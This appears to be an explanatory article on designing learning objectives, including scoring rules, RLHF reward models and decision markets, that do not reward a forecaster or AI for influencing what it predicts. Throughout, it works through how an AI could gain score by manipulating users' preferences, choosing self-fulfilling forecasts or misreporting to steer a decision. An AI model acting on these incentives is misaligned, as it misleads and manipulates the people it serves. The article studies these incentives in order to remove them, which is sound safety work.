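# Designing learning objectives that give no reward for influencing the target being learned

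## What does it mean for an objective to reward changing its own target?

A learning objective is the formula that determines how much credit a machine-learning system earns in training, or how much money a human forecaster earns for a forecast. Many objectives give credit for correctly predicting a target, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, the next word of a text, or the option a customer prefers. The standard formulas come from statistics and are based on the assumption that a forecaster can describe the target but not affect it. If the forecaster can also change the target, the same formulas can reward the change. Researchers in statistics, economics and AI safety study how large this reward is and whether a designer can remove it without also removing the incentive to learn.

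Suppose a software assistant has to predict whether a user will choose option X. It reports a probability p, and its reward is minus the squared error, which is −(1 − p)² if the user picks X and −p² if not. The best possible reward is zero. Without any influence from the assistant, the user picks X half the time, so an assistant that knows this reports 0.5 and gets −0.25 whatever the user chooses. Now suppose the assistant can first send the user a message that raises the chance of X to 0.9. It then reports 0.9 and gets −0.01 nine times in ten and −0.81 one time in ten, for an average of −0.09. Both forecasts are honest and correct, but sending the message raises the assistant's average reward by 0.16, whether it helps or harms the user.

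### Two parts of one score

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The squared-error rule is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

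The property Brier wanted now has a precise definition. The expected score S(p, q) is the average payment to a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q. A rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. Waghmare and Ziegel flip the sign and treat scores as penalties, as most recent statistical work does.

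A scoring rule can look natural without being proper. For example, a rule might give a score of p if X happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, where p is the reported probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the honest report scores 0.52 on average, while a report of 1 scores 0.6, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the version of this rule for continuous quantities is also improper.

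The Brier score passes, and a few lines of algebra show why:

S(p, q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

= −p² + 2pq − q

= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The squared gap (p − q)² is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast p is from the target q and is zero when the forecast is correct. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the entropy term. It measures how unpredictable the user is, peaks at q = 0.5, and does not depend on p. If the forecaster has no power over q, the entropy term is constant, so the only way to do better is to move p closer to q.

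A forecaster that can move q has another way to raise its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this for a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can predict its users better, or it can change them into users who are easier to predict. Both can raise the score by the same amount. If the assistant had left the user alone and wrongly reported 0.9, it would have averaged −0.41. Correcting that error of 0.4 raises the average score by 0.16, the same gain as moving the user by 0.4.

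The other relevant rule is the logarithmic score, or log score, which gives a score of log p if X happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper and splits the same way, with Shannon's entropy in place of q(1 − q) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, in place of the squared gap. With natural logarithms, the honest assistant raises its log score from −0.69 to −0.33 by sending its message, a gain of about 0.37. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. The algebra therefore applies to the training objective of the main AI systems in use, if their predictions can affect what they predict.

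Weather forecasters had encountered the entropy term long before, because it made their scores hard to compare. Some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that a raw score mixes this predictability with the forecaster's skill. The problem was only one of comparison, since forecasters could not make the weather more predictable to raise their scores. Atmospheric scientists tried to correct for it with "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast. The usual skill scores are improper in general, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper.

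### The price of influence

Let G(q) be the best expected score available when the target is q. An honest report achieves this score under a proper rule, so G(q) = S(q, q). For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). The reward for moving the target from p to q is G(q) − G(p), which in the example is G(0.9) − G(0.5) = −0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

For a fixed report p, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line, because q only sets the weights on the scores for the two outcomes. G is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general result that, apart from some technical exclusions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when its scores come from the tangents of a strictly convex G, one with no straight stretches.

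A strictly convex function cannot be constant, so every strictly proper rule gives a higher reward for some targets than for others. The designer can choose only which targets those are, for example by adding a term that depends on the outcome alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use such a term to design a reward for a question-answering AI. They start from a rule that gives a reward of 2oF − o² for an answer o when the true value is F. Subtracting F² turns this into negative squared error and leaves the best answer unchanged, because the AI has no influence over F². Their design ensures this lack of influence by rewarding the AI only when nobody reads its answer.

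Without the condition, the two rules differ. Here is the best expected score at five targets for the Brier score, the log score and two adjusted Brier scores. The adjusted score with a bonus of 1 is Armstrong and O'Rourke's starting rule applied to a yes-or-no choice.

| Rule | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Log | 0 | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0 |
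| Brier, plus 1 if X happens | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Brier, minus 0.4 if X happens | 0 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

All four rules are strictly proper, so a forecaster with no influence would give the same report under each. An assistant with influence would behave differently depending on the rule. Under the plain Brier score, it gains by making the user more predictable in either direction. With the bonus of 1, it gains only by pushing the user towards X. With the charge of 0.4, it gains nothing from the original message, since probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 now give the same expected score, but it would score much higher by talking the user out of X altogether. A designer can equalise the expected scores of any two targets in this way, but a third will always score differently, because a straight line meets a strictly convex curve at no more than two points.

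*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme. This is true of rules that treat the outcomes alike, such as the Brier and log scores, but not of all strictly proper rules. With the bonus of 1, moving the user's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the choice more predictable but lowers the assistant's expected score by 0.24. Convexity guarantees a weaker property that is still a problem. For any target, if we pick one other target on each side of it, at least one of those two gives a higher expected score.

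This curvature can't be removed without also removing a forecaster's reward for learning. Suppose the assistant sends no messages but serves two equally large groups of users, one choosing X with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An assistant that can't tell them apart reports 0.5 every time and averages −0.25. One that learns which group each user belongs to reports 0.9 or 0.1 and averages −0.09. Learning the groups therefore raises the average score by 0.16, the same gain that the message produced. If G were flat, neither learning the groups nor sending the message would raise the score.

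Paying forecasters to gather information was part of the theory early on. In a letter to Martin Shubik, John McCarthy (1981) recalled the two problems in his 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information": how to pay a weatherman so that he gives his actual subjective probabilities, and how to make him carry out the experiments his employer would want done. When the forecaster can influence the weather, the difficulty is to keep paying him for experiments without also paying him for changing the weather.

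None of this shows that a given system would send the message. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, "hidden" when the learner doesn't act on the incentive, and "pursued" when it does. A difference in G shows only that the incentive is present. Hudson lists several ways a trained model could come to act on it. The model might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might select among competing models by their results. Or a model trained entirely on historical data might keep maximising its score in a setting where it knows its predictions have effects.

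### When the target is what people want

The assistant's target was a choice, which is close to a preference, but in reward learning the target is the preference itself. Reward functions, the formulas that measure how well an AI agent is doing, are hard to write by hand, and agents often find unintended ways to score well. Designers therefore have systems infer the reward function from human feedback or behaviour.

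The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number r, assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is one half if the numbers are equal and close to 1 if A's is much higher. The fitting maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded choices, also called the log score. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high r, minus a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

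RLHF thus contains two objectives, and each could reward influence over people's preferences. The reward model is scored on how well it predicts preferences, and lopsided preferences are easier to predict. The language model is rewarded for satisfying the preferences as learned, so it would get more reward if those preferences were easy to satisfy. The same analysis applies to it, with a different function in place of G. Neither model can alter the comparisons while the dataset is fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) attributes the danger to agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time, since such an agent can manipulate the person whose feedback it is learning from. Krueger and colleagues say the issue can arise whenever training uses human feedback. These positions are closer than they look, because a developer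 who collects new comparisons from people who have been using the last model has reconnected learning the reward function with maximising it, though on a slower cycle.

### Three demands

Someone who objects to the assistant's message might want any of three things. The first is accuracy, which means that the report matches the user's actual probability of choosing X, including any effect the assistant has had on it. The second is indifference, which means that the assistant gains nothing from one target over another. The third and most demanding is non-interference, which means that the user would choose X with probability 0.5 no matter what the assistant did.

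The assistant in the example is perfectly accurate but far from indifferent. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate after its own effect on the outcome is taken into account. They consider it undesirable for an expert to have an incentive to bring about the less uncertain fixed points, even if its forecasts are about right. Indifference without accuracy is easy to arrange but useless. An assistant that gets the same reward however it forecasts and whatever happens has no reason to send the message, but it also has no reason to forecast well.

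Indifference is also weaker than non-interference. An assistant with nothing to gain from the message might still send it by accident or for an unrelated reason. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour. They add that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and that having no incentive is often better because people rightly change their minds when they hear good arguments or evidence. For example, if option X is a train that the operator has just cancelled, an assistant under strict non-interference could not tell the user.

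Armstrong and colleagues make a similar distinction for reward learning. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the process's average result. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but the agent can still manipulate some processes that are not riggable.

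The classical theory did not need to distinguish these demands because it assumed the strongest of them, non-interference. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the fourth assumption of McCarthy's 1956 paper, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Under this assumption, indifference follows automatically, and a strictly proper scoring rule is enough to secure accuracy. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules since then makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

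Without the assumption, someone has to decide which of the demands an objective should meet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among the open problems of its Alignment Project. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of the project's research agenda, AISI asks what we want to incentivise when reporting the probability of an event changes that probability.

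## What goes wrong with scoring rules when a prediction affects its outcome?

The assistant in the earlier example changed its user's choice with a message and then forecast the result honestly. Often the forecast itself moves the target. If a newspaper publishes a high chance of a bank run, some readers will withdraw their money because of it. The published number describes the target, but it is also the forecaster's only means of moving the target somewhere that scores better. When the forecast affects the target in this way, the number with the highest expected score under any strictly proper rule is almost never the accurate one.

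Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction's effect on its outcome with a function f. An expert, who may be a human or an AI, reports a probability p, and the event then has true probability f(p). The expert knows f, but the person paying for the forecast does not. The expert's expected score is S(p, f(p)), and the best report is the p that maximizes it. The classical theory is the special case in which f is constant.

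### Forecasts that make themselves true

In this notation, a fixed point is a report for which f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can act on a forecast only if the probability they read is close to the one they will face. In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and the readers' reaction gives

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

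The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those three forecasts matches the probability that results from it. Any other forecast becomes wrong when depositors react to it. For instance, a forecast of 0.3 reassures enough depositors to lower the probability to about 0.25.

Under the Brier score, the AI averages −0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9, and −0.24 at 0.6. It can beat all three by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and gives an average score of −0.054. This forecast overstates the danger by about five percentage points and makes a run very likely, when a forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate and harmless.

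Economists argued for decades about whether a public forecast can be accurate when publishing it changes the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that an accurate forecast exists if the public's reaction is continuous. If an event's actual probability varies continuously with the published probability, the two must be equal for at least one forecast. Their proofs gave no method for finding that forecast. Perdomo supplies one that learns from data and works even if the public's reaction jumps. It requires that the predictor may randomise and that "accurate" means passing a set of statistical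 tests chosen in advance.

Perdomo also shows that an accurate predictor can have the largest squared error of all the predictors compared when each is scored on the outcomes it brings about. Perdomo treats this as a weakness of accuracy as a goal, since a predictor could have done better by steering people towards more predictable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues see that steering as the problem. The bank run example favours their view, at least for an objective meant to produce information, because the depositors don't benefit from the AI's higher score.

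### Why the best report misses the fixed point

By Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, the expected score of a report p follows the tangent to G at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

Now replace q with f(p) and differentiate with respect to p. Two terms cancel, which leaves

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

The first term pulls the report towards accuracy and vanishes at a fixed point. The second is the reward for influence: f′(p) is how far the target moves for a small change in the report, and G′(p) is how much the score gains from that movement. At the best report the two must balance, unless the best report is 0 or 1. Setting the sum to zero gives

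p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p)

The left side is the forecast's error. It can be zero only if the right side is also zero, so an accurate report can be optimal only where the target does not respond to changes in the report or where the slope of G is zero.

Take a mild case. Left alone, an event has probability 0.6, and the true probability moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the expert says, so f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6). The only fixed point is 0.6. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2. The condition becomes

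p − f(p) = 0.25(p − 0.5)

0.75p − 0.45 = 0.25p − 0.125

p = 0.65

When the expert reports 0.65, the true probability becomes 0.6125 and the average score is −0.23875, which is higher than the −0.24 an honest report of 0.6 would have averaged. The report of 0.65 loses 0.0014 because it is inaccurate, but gains 0.0027 because it makes the event more predictable.

This gain is tiny, but no strictly proper rule can remove it by making the penalty for errors a little larger. The penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of moving the target grows in proportion to the error, so the benefit is larger for any small enough departure from 0.6. If the forecast is self-defeating, so that f slopes downwards, the expert shifts the report in the opposite direction for the same reason.

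Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this. The first is that, for every strictly proper rule and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction f has p* as its only fixed point, but a different report scores higher. If the outcome's probability always equals the forecast, some other forecast p′ has a higher expected score than p* because G is strictly convex. If the reaction instead moves that probability very slightly from the forecast towards p*, then p* is the only fixed point, but the expected score of p′ barely changes, so p′ still scores higher than p*.

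Their second result shows that this case is typical. If f is a smooth function drawn at random, and its value and slope at each point vary continuously, then with probability one the best report is not a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. For such a fixed point to be best, f would need to have slope zero there, or the fixed point would need to be exactly at the minimum of G, which is 0.5 for the Brier score. A random smooth f has probability zero of meeting either condition. The result depends on the assumption about how f is drawn, which gives no weight to reactions that are exactly flat. When nobody changes the event after reading the forecast, f is flat and honesty is still best.

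### How large is the error?

The balance condition also bounds the error. Let L be the steepest slope of f, which is the most that the true probability can move per unit of change in the report. In the yes-or-no case, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′|/G″. This bound is L/2 for the Brier score and about 0.22L for the log score. In the worked case, L is 0.25, so the Brier bound is 0.125, and the actual error is 0.0375.

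If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. This second guarantee is useless when L is close to 1. In one construction by Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8 and is flat after that. The only fixed point is 0.8, with an average Brier score of −0.16. A report of 0 lowers the true probability to 0.024 and averages −0.024, the best available score. The expert's record would look almost perfectly accurate, even though the expert's report made a likely event rare.

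Oesterheld and colleagues simulated cases between these extremes, with two outcomes whose probabilities changed linearly with the forecast. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit. At steeper slopes they shrank, because the actual probability followed the forecast more closely and the forecast could not go below 0 or above 1.

They then moved to five outcomes and the quadratic score, a form of the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random reactions, each a matrix that turns the reported distribution into the true one. Each column was a random distribution over the five outcomes, giving their true probabilities if the expert declared one particular outcome certain. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948. The average inaccuracy was 0.100 and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.152, both measured as the square root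 of the summed squared differences. An expert who shifted seven percentage points from one outcome to another would have an inaccuracy of 0.100. A quarter of the runs had an inaccuracy below 0.042, and a quarter had one above 0.138.

The strength of the expert's influence correlated only weakly with the error, at 0.31. The fixed point's distance from an even spread over the outcomes correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.41. This fits the formula, because the Brier score's pull gets stronger away from the even spread. The averages depend on how the random matrices are drawn, and nobody has shown that real forecasts affect outcomes in the way such matrices describe.

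There is less evidence from actual forecasters, and it is harder to interpret. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) studies a forecaster who predicts a number, such as inflation, for a policymaker who then acts on the prediction. The forecaster wants to minimize squared error. If he knows exactly how the policymaker will react, his best forecast is unbiased. This seems to contradict the 0.65 example, where the expert knew f exactly and still misreported.

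The two results agree once variance is taken into account. Expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome. In the inflation model, the random part of inflation has the same variance at every level, so moving inflation doesn't make it easier to predict. A yes-or-no event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so changing q can make the event easier to predict. If the forecaster is unsure how strongly the policymaker will react, the variance of inflation also depends on the forecast. The best forecast is then biased, because the forecaster deliberately makes it respond less to what he knows.

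Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare this with the inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff. Between 1980 and 2019, the forecasts were biased for long stretches, and the direction of the bias changed. By the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation. Economists usually take such patterns as signs that the forecaster is irrational or minds errors in one direction more than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that a rational forecaster who minimizes ordinary squared error could also produce them, though they don't claim that feedback is the only cause.

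### Can a better scoring rule repair this?

The error is proportional to G′/G″. The designer can't control f′ but can choose G, so the natural fix is to choose a G whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, for which G′/G″ is 1/K at every p. The error in a yes-or-no forecast is then at most L/K, which the designer can make as small as desired by raising K. The expert receives e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't.

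The drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a given misreport varies greatly with the true probability q, in proportion to e^(Kq). To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 when L is 0.25, the designer needs K = 25. The penalty for a small error is then about 270,000 times as large at a true probability of 0.75 as at 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert would have millions of dollars at stake in one part of the range and cents in another, and that an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

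Part of this comes from the exponential's asymmetry. Using e^(K(p − 0.5)) + e^(−K(p − 0.5)) as G gives the same guarantee and treats the two outcomes alike. The table below compares four rules on the worked case. Its last column gives the largest ratio between the penalties for the same small error at two true probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Rule | Best report | True probability | Error | Ratio of stakes |
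|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.650 | 0.613 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Log | 0.646 | 0.611 | 0.034 | 1.3 |
| Exponential, K = 25 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.010 | about 270,000 |
| Symmetric exponential, K = 25 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.010 | about 260 |

A ratio of 260 is much more manageable, but the ratio still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this happens with every rule that has such a guarantee. For L = 0.25 and a permitted error of 0.001, their formula implies a ratio of at least about 1,900 between 0.25 and 0.75. At a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives no useful minimum, so the theorem establishes the trend better than the exact ratio.

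A second practical difficulty is that the designer has to choose K before knowing f, so the guarantee depends on the assumed limit on L. If the expert's influence is ten times stronger than the designer assumed, the permitted error is ten times larger.

### Why three outcomes are harder than two

When there are three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes can't guarantee accurate predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given amount of influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can guarantee predictions will stay below.

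In an election with three candidates, an expert can sometimes raise their expected score by misreporting the chances of two candidates in a way that helps the third. Suppose that A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, that B and C have 25 per cent each, and that any forecast giving B and C different chances helps A. Under the quadratic score, the expert gets twice the reported probability of the eventual winner, minus the sum of the squares of all three reported probabilities. The honest report has an expected score of 0.375. If the expert instead gives B 28 per cent and C 22 per cent, and this raises A's chance to 51 per cent, the expected score is about 0.378. The false difference between B and C raises the expected score only because it helps A.

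A steeper rule cannot remove this incentive. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. Contour lines on the bowl join forecasts that score equally well when they are true. The expert in the proof misreports sideways, along a contour, and the target moves uphill in response, across the contours. The gain from the uphill movement is proportional to the steepness of the bowl. The loss from a small sideways misreport is proportional to the steepness multiplied by how sharply the contour bends. Making the bowl steeper increases both, so the designer would need contours that bend sharply everywhere. This is geometrically impossible, because a contour that encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle and touches it bends no more sharply than the circle at the point where they touch.

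With two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so every misreport moves up or down the slope of G. The designer can make the curvature of G along that line as large as necessary relative to its slope, as the exponential rule does.

It is unclear how bad the three-outcome case is. When L is small, the proof rules out any guarantee better than about 0.013L. The quadratic score guarantees 0.82L. The best possible guarantee lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than sixty, so a designer might still gain a lot from choosing the rule well.

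All these results allow f to be any function up to a certain steepness. Knowing more about f can change the problem. For example, if a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision someone makes after reading it, the expert can give a separate forecast for each possible action, as in the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues study.

### Paying for honesty with audits

Another approach is to audit the expert and fine misreports, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) does for the yes-or-no problem. Let b be the probability that the event would have had without the forecast. An auditor catches a misreport with a probability that rises with the gap between the report p and b, and an expert who is caught pays a fine c. If the chance of being caught is (p − b)², the expected fine is c(p − b)².

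In the first of Chan's two models, called drift, the true probability moves part of the way from b to the report. In the worked case above, where b = 0.6, Chan's formula for the best report under the Brier score reduces to 0.6 + 0.05/(2c + 1). The best report is 0.65 without audits (c = 0), 0.617 when c = 1, and 0.602 when c = 10. No finite c makes it exactly 0.6, and Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. At the honest report, the slope of the fine is zero but the slope of the reward is not, so the fine cannot cancel the incentive to shift the report. In practice, an error as small as the 0.002 left when c = 10 would matter to few people.

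Chan's exact solution is to stop using a proper scoring rule and instead pay the expert a fixed salary minus the expected fine. The expert can then increase their pay only by narrowing the gap between p and b, so the best report is b. In the terms used earlier, this scheme keeps the divergence and drops the entropy term. This is possible because the auditor supplies the underlying probability, so the pay no longer depends only on the report and the outcome. The expert still has a reason to learn.

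The scheme is weakest here because, as Chan acknowledges, the fine requires some knowledge of the true probability. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm. An auditor who could easily measure b every time would hardly need the expert, so the scheme makes most sense where audits are possible but expensive, as when investigators can subpoena a financial institution's documents.

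Auditing against b has a further problem in Chan's second model, called reversion, where a confident forecast pushes the result back towards an even chance, as when a sure winner's supporters stay at home. If b is 0.8, a report of 0.8 lowers the true probability to 0.69, so the report that Chan's scheme rewards is 11 percentage points too high. The fixed point is about 0.73. With the Brier score and no audit, the expert would report about 0.68 and the true probability would be about 0.76. Chan's standard is the probability if nobody had published a forecast, but a voter reading the forecast probably wants to know the probability now that it has been published. An auditor could instead compare the report with f(p), the true probability after publication. Every fixed point would then earn the same reward, so the expert would have no reason to prefer one to another, but the auditor would have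 to know f(p).

### Which accurate forecast?

Even if the designer settles for the exponential rule and gets the error as low as desired, the bank run still has three accurate forecasts, and the AI still isn't indifferent between them. Because G is convex, a fixed point that lies between two others never scores best, so the AI will never favour 0.6. The Brier score gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same score, but the exponential rule always gives the higher one a better score. With K set at 125, which keeps the error below 0.01 for this f, the AI scores best by reporting about 0.91, and this forecast is accurate because making it gives a run a probability of about 0.91.

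Here the designer could swap the roles of the two outcomes, so that the rule favours the lowest fixed point. To do this, the designer only needs to know that bank runs are bad. Swapping helps less with a question such as whether a user will choose option X, where neither answer is safer and the designer doesn't want the AI to favour either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such forecasters only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. Somebody would have to establish both conditions without knowing f. They also discuss training methods that hold the target fixed while adjusting the forecast. These methods can reach a fixed point without ranking the alternatives, although which one they reach depends on where they start.

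More recently, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, with the set determined by a rule fixed in advance. He argues that people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced, so the design should remove the forecaster's choice among self-fulfilling answers rather than its influence. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling.

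Let f(C) be the probability of success after the system announces a set C of probabilities. A reader may act on only part of C, so Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader adopting some part of it, including the empty part, which stands for no answer. Several sets can satisfy this condition, and the system must report the smallest. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging C can only add to the possible results. The system can approximate this set by starting with f(∅), the probability of success after no answer, and repeatedly adding the probabilities that would follow from announcing the set it has so far.

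In the startup example, the probability is 0.4 if the founder gets no answer. The smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated reactions starting from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. Heitzig also gives a variant that must include every fixed point. This gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, which treats the possible futures evenly but tells the founder very little. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, but they can do so once, publicly, before anyone asks a question.

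Heitzig would train a network to predict what follows each hypothetical announcement, score it on the actual outcome with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and use a separate procedure to search for the set to announce. He does not score the set itself, and notes that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting sets. The network's predictions still affect the outcome they are scored on, because they determine the announcement. The design therefore depends on training that never passes credit back to the network through the choice of announcement. It also needs reliable predictions for announcements that are never made, although only the announced set has an outcome to check against. Heitzig lists how to estimate the other outcomes among his open questions.

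## What do decision markets show about forecasts that steer a choice?

A forecast often changes its outcome only because somebody reads it and makes a decision. In that case the forecaster can predict what would follow from each possible action, without predicting the decision itself, and the decision maker can compare these predictions and choose. *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999) proposed having speculators make the predictions. In one of its examples, traders could compare the level of crime they expect if the government adopts gun control with the level they expect if it doesn't.

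*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a decision market for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company opens a separate prediction market on the profitability of each investment. Traders take turns revising the forecasts, and each earns the difference between the score of the new forecast and the score of the one it replaced. When trading ends, the company reads the final forecasts and makes one of the investments. In Hanson's version, it then cancels all bets on the other, because nobody will find out how that investment would have turned out.

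Asking for conditional forecasts can make accurate forecasting possible again, but it also gives the forecaster a new reason to misreport.

### When conditioning on the action works

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the published probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability is correct. The forecaster can instead publish two probabilities of many infections, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers choose distancing because its probability is lower, and the forecast is correct. It would also have been correct if they had chosen not to impose distancing.

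Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if its probability, given the action, is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. It can fail if some people read an infection forecast and stay at home whatever the government orders, because the number of infections without a distancing order then depends on how alarming the forecast was. The forecaster could also condition on how many people stay at home, but would then need a separate forecast for every combination of government order and public response, and policymakers control only the order.

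A hidden common cause is easier to overlook. Suppose officials also receive private hospital reports, which half the time indicate a severe wave. With distancing in place, hospitals overflow in 60 per cent of severe waves and 20 per cent of mild ones. After a reassuring forecast, officials impose distancing only if the reports indicate a severe wave, so hospitals overflow in 60 per cent of the cases with distancing. After an alarming forecast, officials impose distancing regardless of the reports, and hospitals overflow in 40 per cent of cases. The chance of overflow given distancing again depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision.

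In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a version of this problem that he calls decision selection bias. Futarchy is his word for government by decision market. This bias occurs when information that affects the decision may come out after traders have set their prices. The prices then partly reflect what the decision would reveal about the world, as well as what it would cause.

The first theorem of Boeken and colleagues concerns a designer who knows which variables affect which others, but not how. If every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action, a correct conditional forecast always exists. If another route is possible, at least one system that fits the designer's knowledge has no correct forecast. The proof constructs such a system by adding a reaction along the other route that makes any forecast wrong. Some systems with another route may still have a correct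 forecast, but the designer has no guarantee of one. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Talking an action down

Even under forecast-invariance, the expert can influence which action the decision maker takes, and therefore which forecast is scored. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this influence is enough to give the expert an incentive to lie.

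In their example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The decision maker asks one expert for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the expert the log score of that forecast. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expert's average score is −0.693. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, which is easier to predict because it usually fails. This raises the expert's average score by 0.131, to −0.562, and halves the decision maker's chance of success. The lie goes undetected because the forecast for action 2 is correct and nobody tries action 1.

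Othman and Sandholm studied a single expert advising a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, removes the expert's incentive to steer the choice by misreporting those chances. Strictly proper symmetric rules give higher expected scores for more predictable outcomes, so the expert always expects a higher score from an action with a 0.25 chance of success than from one with a 0.5 chance.

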